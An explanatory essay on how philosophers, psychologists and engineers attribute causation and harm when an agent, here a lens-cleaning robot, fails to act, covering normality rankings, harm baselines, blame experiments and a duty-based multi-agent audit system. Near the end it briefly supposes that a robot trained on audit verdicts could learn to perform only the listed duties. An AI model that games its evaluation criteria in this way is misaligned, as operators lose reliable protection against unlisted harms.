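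Applying the duty one step at a time takes more care. If each wipe removes only that step's dust, the stepwise penalty is 1 per step, or 6 in total. But if a single wipe cleans the whole lens, the shortfall is 1 after the first step, 2 after the second, and so on. These add up to 21, even though the camera had only 10 points to lose. Using rollouts in which the robot wipes from then on brings the total back to 6, but the whole penalty falls on step 6, because until then the robot could still have cleaned everything. For neglect that builds up slowly, it is simpler to compare the whole run with one in which the robot does its job throughout.

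### Who killed the flowers?

Philosophers call a failure to act an omission, and they disagree about whether omissions cause anything. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a homeowner who goes on holiday in hot, dry weather. The next-door neighbour doesn't water the flowers, and they die. If $H$ is 1 for hot weather, $W$ is 1 for watering and $D$ is 1 for dead flowers, then

$$D = H \times (1 - W)$$

Cool weather would have saved the flowers, and so would watering, so the equation gives no reason to prefer one cause to the other. Halpern and Hitchcock represent the disagreement with different normality rankings of three situations:

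- $s_{\text{actual}}$: the weather is hot, nobody waters the flowers and they die.
- $s_{\text{cool}}$: the weather is cool, nobody waters the flowers and they live.
- $s_{\text{watered}}$: the weather is hot, the neighbour waters the flowers and they live.

In the table, $\succ$ means "more normal than", $\succeq$ means "at least as normal as" and $\equiv$ means "equally normal".

| Position | Philosophers who hold it | Ranking |
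|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes | Beebee, Moore | $s_{\text{cool}} \succ s_{\text{actual}} \succ s_{\text{watered}}$ |
| Omissions are always causes in such cases | Lewis, Schaffer | $s_{\text{cool}} \equiv s_{\text{watered}} \succeq s_{\text{actual}}$, or with $s_{\text{cool}}$ slightly ahead |
| Omissions are causes of a secondary kind | Dowe, Hall | $s_{\text{cool}} \succ s_{\text{watered}} \succeq s_{\text{actual}}$ |
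| It depends on what the neighbour should have done | McGrath | $s_{\text{watered}} \succeq s_{\text{actual}}$ only if there was a duty or expectation to water |

If we apply a no-op default to every agent in every situation, we get the first ranking, where not acting is always more normal than acting. To show that the robot's neglect caused the dirty lens, we need a witness in which the robot wipes it. Under this ranking, that witness is less normal than what happened, so it doesn't count. The same is true of every other omission, because its witness has to include the missing action. The dust still counts as a cause, since the ranking allows a witness with a cleaner room, but the robot is excused however clear its instructions were.

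This ranking also requires a clear line between acting and not acting. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath is doing something or just not breathing. Similarly, suppose a robot holds a dust cover in front of the lens and then lets its motors relax, so that the cover drops. The log shows a command of zero force, which looks like an omission, but an onlooker would say the robot let go of the cover. If omissions are never causes, the verdict depends on which description the investigator prefers.

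The second position avoids that difficulty but implies too many causes. If the neighbour's omission killed the flowers, so did the omission of every other neighbour who could have watered them. Likewise, every robot that could have reached the lens and every technician who walked past would be a cause of the dirt. This is a practical problem for AI systems because bad outcomes typically result from a combination of people's behaviour, system failures and somebody's inaction or poor oversight, as *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes.

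Treating omissions as secondary causes ranks the dust above the agent's neglect as a cause of the sensor's failure. That seems backwards in a workshop, where dust is normal and skipping the cleaning is unusual.

The fourth position fits our case best. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that the neighbour's omission might count as a cause if the neighbour had promised to water the flowers, if the two had a standing agreement, or if the neighbour saw them wilting and could easily have saved them. It wouldn't count if the neighbour was also out of town and nobody expected any help. By the same reasoning, the robot assigned to clean the lens is a cause of the dirt, but a welding robot across the room isn't.

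### How rules change people's judgments

Experiments support the idea that people's causal judgments depend on rules, although most of these experiments are about actions. In a 2008 study by Knobe and Fraser, which Halpern and Hitchcock describe, a receptionist keeps pens on a desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors should buy their own. In practice both take them. One morning a professor and an assistant each take a pen, and the receptionist later has no pen to write down an important message.

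Each participant rated one statement, either that the professor had caused the problem or that the assistant had, so nobody had to choose between the two. The scale ran from −3 (completely disagree) to 3 (completely agree). The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant, although the problem would not have happened without both of them.

A second team repeated the experiment with a scale from 1 to 7. Halpern and Hitchcock give its averages as 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. The difference of 1.54 points is still statistically significant, but it is less than half the earlier difference of 3.4. The professor's average is almost exactly at the midpoint, so these participants didn't agree overall that the professor had caused the problem.

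When the team changed the story so that the professor was also allowed to take pens, the average ratings were 3.0 for the professor and 3.53 for the assistant. The assistant's rating rose by about a point even though nothing about the assistant had changed. Halpern and Hitchcock take this kind of shift as evidence that people judge causes partly by comparing them with each other.

A rule can change which cause people name first. Güver describes an experiment in which participants judged a story about a cat that startles Lauren, who sidesteps into the path of Mark, a rollerblader, and they collide. Participants overwhelmingly named the cat as the cause, but when the story included a ban on rollerblading on the footpath, they overwhelmingly named Mark.

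Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), who repeated the pen study, doubt that what is usual matters in the same way as what is allowed. They think people who say that somebody "caused" a bad outcome mostly mean that the person is responsible for it. In *Two types of typicality*, they distinguish what is typical of a group from what is typical of an individual. They predicted that the group's habits would not affect judgments about the pens, but that people would be more willing to call someone a cause if that person regularly behaved this way, just as a habitual jaywalker seems more to blame for an accident than someone who rarely jaywalks. They report that their results matched both predictions.

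If habits make behaviour normal, then when a robot has skipped the cleaning all week, today's neglect is less of a cause than a first lapse would be. Sytsma and colleagues' view implies that it should be more of a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that a habit can have the opposite effect in a related case. If the homeowner knew the neighbour was unreliable, they expect people to shift some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing that neighbour. Both views could be right, since a habit can make the robot look worse and also make its operator look careless for relying on it, but neither is a reason to use the robot's habits as the default.

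### How people judge inaction by machines

People tend to judge killing as worse than letting die, and this seems to be largely because they see the person who let someone die as less of a cause. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction between acting and not acting affects moral judgments mainly through such judgments about causes. A no-op default therefore has some support in ordinary thinking, at least when nobody had a duty to act.

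But people may not be as lenient with robots. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About*, gave people a dilemma in which an agent can either do nothing and let four people die or sacrifice one person to save them. In three studies, people blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed a human more for acting.

PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* reports an experiment that doesn't fit this pattern neatly. It used two versions of a similar dilemma, and participants' ratings of how moral or wrong the decision was didn't depend on whether a human or an AI made it. In one version, though, participants thought the AI deserved more blame than a human for acting, the opposite of what we would expect if people wanted machines to step in.

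*Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) is closer to the case of the unwiped lens because it varies whether an agent broke a norm. In the first two studies, people blamed agents that violated norms more than agents that followed them, and the effect was the same for humans and machines. In the third, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. If this carries over to maintenance, people will care more about whether cleaning the lens was the agent's job than about whether the agent was a robot. The dilemmas are weaker evidence on this question because they make inaction fatal and action nearly as bad, whereas wiping a lens has almost no downside.

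### A default action

Work on the definition of harm has had to deal with neglect too, and it offers several alternatives to doing nothing. The standard account says that an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues turn this into a formula in which the modeller chooses the comparison:

$$h(a,x,y) = \int_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\ \max\{0,\ U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

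Here $a$ is the action taken, $x$ the circumstances, $y$ the actual outcome and $U$ how good the result is for the person affected. The default action is $\bar a$, and $y^*$ is an outcome it might have had. The formula averages the loss over these possible outcomes, given everything known about what happened, and counts any gain as zero. If chance plays no part and $U$ is the camera's condition, the formula reduces to our charge. The harm from leaving the lens unwiped is then 0 if the default is standing idle and 6 if the default is wiping the lens.

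Richens and colleagues compare two treatments that both raise survival from 50% to 80%. With no treatment as the default, the formula gives an expected harm of 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4. Benefit minus harm is therefore 0.3 for both, and the researchers prove that this difference always equals the change in expected utility. An agent that cares only about survival is thus indifferent between the treatments. If we subtract a penalty of $\lambda h$ from its utility, with $\lambda$ above zero, it chooses the first.

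Now suppose a patient gets no treatment and dies. If a doctor had a duty to give the first treatment, the default is giving it. That treatment would have cured this patient with probability 0.6, so the harm is 0.6. For a bystander with no duty of care, the default is not treating the patient. The bystander followed that default, so the harm is 0.

Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default and consider this freedom an advantage. They compare the choice to one in drug trials, where researchers decide whether to test a drug against a placebo or another drug. They also allow a default policy, which suits a robot that should wipe at every step.

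### A default level of well-being

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that an agent can do its duty and still cause harm. They imagine a doctor who prescribes the right medicine to a patient with a very rare allergy. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, the doctor has taken the default action and the harm counts as zero.

The same bad luck can affect a camera. Suppose the robot wipes the lens as instructed, but grit in the cloth leaves the camera at 2. If the default is to wipe, the default robot would have used the same cloth, so the charge is 2 − 2 = 0. If the default is to stay idle, the camera would have ended at 4, so the charge is 4 − 2 = 2. Richens and colleagues discuss an allergy case and choose no treatment as the default, because they are asking what the treatment did, not whether the doctor behaved properly. The objection is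 therefore weaker than it looks, but it shows that an investigator may need one default for damage and another for neglect.

Beckers and colleagues instead use a default utility $d$, the level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action, or a failure to act, harms the person if two conditions hold:

1. The actual outcome is worse than $d$.
2. The agent's behaviour, compared with some alternative, caused this outcome instead of a better one.

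The second condition uses the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, so it also covers preemption. In the first, $d$ separates neglect from failing to help. A waiter who gets no tip is worse off than with one. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, Beckers and colleagues would count this as harm. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, $d$ is lower and there is no harm. The robot's neglect of our camera is harmful if the owner could expect a clean lens, because $d$ is then 10. If nobody had arranged for cleaning, $d$ is 4 and the outcome isn't below it, so there is no harm.

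The second condition also depends on which alternatives the modeller includes. In another of their examples, a self-driving car that would hit a stationary car within 8 seconds steers into a safety fence instead, injuring Bob, the driver. The system's standard assumes a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the manufacturer gave the car only two options, to steer into the fence or to carry on. Carrying on would have been worse for Bob. But Bob says that with a warning he could have avoided both collisions, and if he is right, a model that includes the warning gives him a stronger claim. The manufacturer's model doesn't include the failure to warn him. Similarly, if a model of our robot leaves out the option "call a technician", it can't show that the robot failed to call one.

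The default utility has a more serious problem when several agents could have helped. It describes what the owner could expect, but doesn't specify who should have provided it. With $d$ at 10, the cleaning robot meets both conditions, but so does the welding robot across the room if it could have reached the lens. Richens and colleagues can distinguish the two by giving the cleaning robot a default of wiping the lens and the welding robot a default of leaving it alone. A default action is therefore more useful than a default utility for deciding which agent neglected a sensor.

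### Very wrong, but not a harm

One could also accept the zero charge. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman defends the "worse than nothing" account, on which the baseline is a world where you left the person alone, and you have harmed them if they would have been better off in that world. Immerman argues for this account by drawing three lessons from the problems of its rivals.

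A baseline should hold outside factors constant. If a patient's disease gets worse during treatment but would have progressed faster without the treatment, a before-and-after comparison wrongly makes the treatment look harmful. The starting-state baseline fails in the dust case for the same reason. A baseline should also be neutral. If an attacker would otherwise have carried out an even worse attack, comparing the actual attack with that alternative wrongly makes it look harmless.

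The third lesson is a reason not to base the comparison on duties. The rival moral-minimum account compares the agent with someone who met their obligations and did nothing more. Immerman describes a parent who throws a rock at a dog to stop it from attacking a toddler. The parent was obligated to throw the rock, so on this account the throw did no harm, but it clearly injured the dog. Immerman concludes that harm and obligation are independent.

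Neglect can then be very wrong without being a harm. If you ignore a niece you are supposed to be watching at the beach and she drowns, you have done something terrible, but drowning her yourself would have been worse. Counting both as harm makes that difference harder to explain. On this view, the inaction baseline correctly gives 0 for the unwiped lens, and the robot's failure to wipe it should be assessed separately, under its duties.

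Immerman's wording also helps with the no-op, because an agent can do nothing *to the camera* while still doing other things. A robot holding a heavy load over the camera can leave the camera alone and keep holding the load, and a driver can leave a dashboard camera alone while steering round a bend. The comparison no longer requires the load to fall or the car to crash. But somebody has to decide which actions count as doing something to the camera, and dropping the dust cover is again a borderline case.

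Separating damage from neglect works well in an incident report. The owner can read that the robot did 0 points of damage and failed to prevent 6. But a system that reports only damage will miss the neglect, so it still needs a list of duties.

### Missing actions in an audit

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, have built such a list into a system for investigating accidents that involve many machines and AI models. Agents sign every message they send to each other, and they include the messages they are acting on and the effect the new message should have. The operator registers each agent's duties in advance. If an agent doesn't take an action that its duties required, the missing action becomes a variable in the causal model, just as a sent message does, so a supervisor who had a duty to order a halt and never did can count as a cause of the accident.

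After an incident, the system first removes commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to the rest and grades each cause:

$$\rho(X^*, W^*) = \frac{1}{|X^*| + |W^*|}$$

$X^*$ is a smallest set of events we have to change to prevent the outcome, and $W^*$ is the set of other facts we hold at their actual values while doing so. An agent's responsibility is the highest grade of any cause it took part in. If two robots strike a camera at once and either blow would have destroyed it, we have to remove both blows to save it, so each robot gets 1/2. If two robots were both supposed to wipe a lens and neither did, one wipe by either would have kept it clean, so each gets 1. The grades measure how much depended on each agent rather than dividing up the blame, so they needn't add up to 1.

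Finally, the system reruns the incident with the cause removed and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a set margin. For an omission, removing the cause means adding the missing action. The verdict for each agent lists which duties it had, which it breached, whether the breach made a difference and how serious the outcome was.

Du and Chen restrict the method to outcomes that become true at a particular moment, so we need to set a threshold for dust that builds up gradually. If the operator defines failure as a condition below 5, the camera fails at step 6. One extra wipe at any step would have left the condition at 5, so a single missing wipe is a cause and the robot's responsibility is 1. The robot also breached its duty, so it would be culpable under the system.

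### How well the audit worked

Du and Chen tested the system on a team of language models solving arithmetic problems and on simulated accidents with structures taken from 42 public records of robot accidents. They measured the total difference between the reported and true grades, so lower numbers are better. The last column covers accidents caused by a missing action.

| Method | Error on language-model teams | Error on simulated omissions |
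|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads the whole log and names a culprit | 0.589 | 0.500 |
| Removing one message at a time | 0.408 | 0.500 |
| Shapley values, which average each agent's contribution over many groupings | 0.223 | 0.667 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.500 |
| Audita with duties | 0.170 | 0.000 |

A version of Audita that never sees the correct answers to the arithmetic problems did about as well as the full version, with an error of 0.159. The comparison between Audita and its version without duties is the most informative, because both use the same causal method. In a further test, 74 simulated workers were struck during maintenance because nobody had ordered a halt before they entered. Audita assigned all the blame to the missing order every time. A method that removes one message at a time always assigned it to the machine that moved, although that machine had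 followed its instructions. Language-model judges blamed an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs unless the list of candidates included the supervisor who had stayed silent.

Du and Chen computed the true grades by rerunning each simulation and using the same kind of responsibility grade as the system, together with the duties. The perfect scores therefore show that the system correctly calculates what it was designed to calculate, but not that people would consider the result fair or that it would work on physical robots, which Du and Chen haven't tried. When the system had only static logs that it couldn't rerun, it did no better than most of the language-model judges at naming the responsible agent.

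The guarantees also assume that the system can rerun every component exactly, that agents influence each other only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. The second assumption is doubtful in a workshop, where one robot can blow dust onto another's camera without sending a message. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, 0.157 of the responsibility went undetected, although the system still didn't assign anyone too much of it.

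The duties also protect an innocent agent from blame when an attacker arranges an accident that only that agent could have prevented. If omissions are always causes, the agent is a cause like any other. Du and Chen ran 600 incidents with this attack and a related one. The innocent agent's causal responsibility rose to 1 in all of them, but the system never found it culpable, because it had breached no duty.

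### A duty nobody wrote down

The main objection to this approach is that whoever writes the list of duties beforehand may leave some out. If the list includes wiping the lens but not reporting a crack in it, failing to report a crack isn't a breach. The missing report doesn't appear in the causal model either, since Audita creates variables for missing actions only where a duty required them. A robot trained on these verdicts could learn to perform only the listed duties.

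A general duty to "prevent damage to the camera" would cover every case but is hard to apply. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that we can't tell whether someone has violated a norm such as "don't cause problems" until we have decided what they caused, so the norm can't help us decide that. A duty such as "if the image loses contrast, wipe the lens or call a technician" is narrower, but an investigator can use the log to check whether the agent followed it before asking what made the camera fail.

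Better drafting can't fully solve the problem. Du and Chen prove a limit on any standard based only on an agent's recorded conduct and the inputs it acted on. If an agent can follow its duties and still make an honest mistake, no such standard can both clear every agent that followed the rules and identify every agent whose wrong output caused the accident. For instance, a robot might wipe the lens exactly as instructed and leave a film it had no way to detect. To catch that, the standard would have to include its own check of whether the lens was clean, which was the robot's job.

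The verdict also depends on which duties are on the list. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the duties, 69.8% of the verdicts on culpability flipped. Any report of such a verdict should therefore include the duties. Duties can also conflict, as when a robot has to hold a load steady at the moment it should be wiping. Unless the operator has ranked them, the robot will breach one whatever it does.

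The objection shows that something can go wrong even when no agent has breached a duty. It is a much weaker reason to go back to the no-op as the default, because that default misses every kind of neglect and an incomplete list of duties misses only some. The operator can also look for gaps in the list by comparing the camera with its starting state. If the lens has lost 6 points and no agent had a duty to clean it, that still counts as a loss, and the list needs another entry. The new entry should apply only to later runs, because otherwise whoever writes it could decide after the accident which robot to blame.
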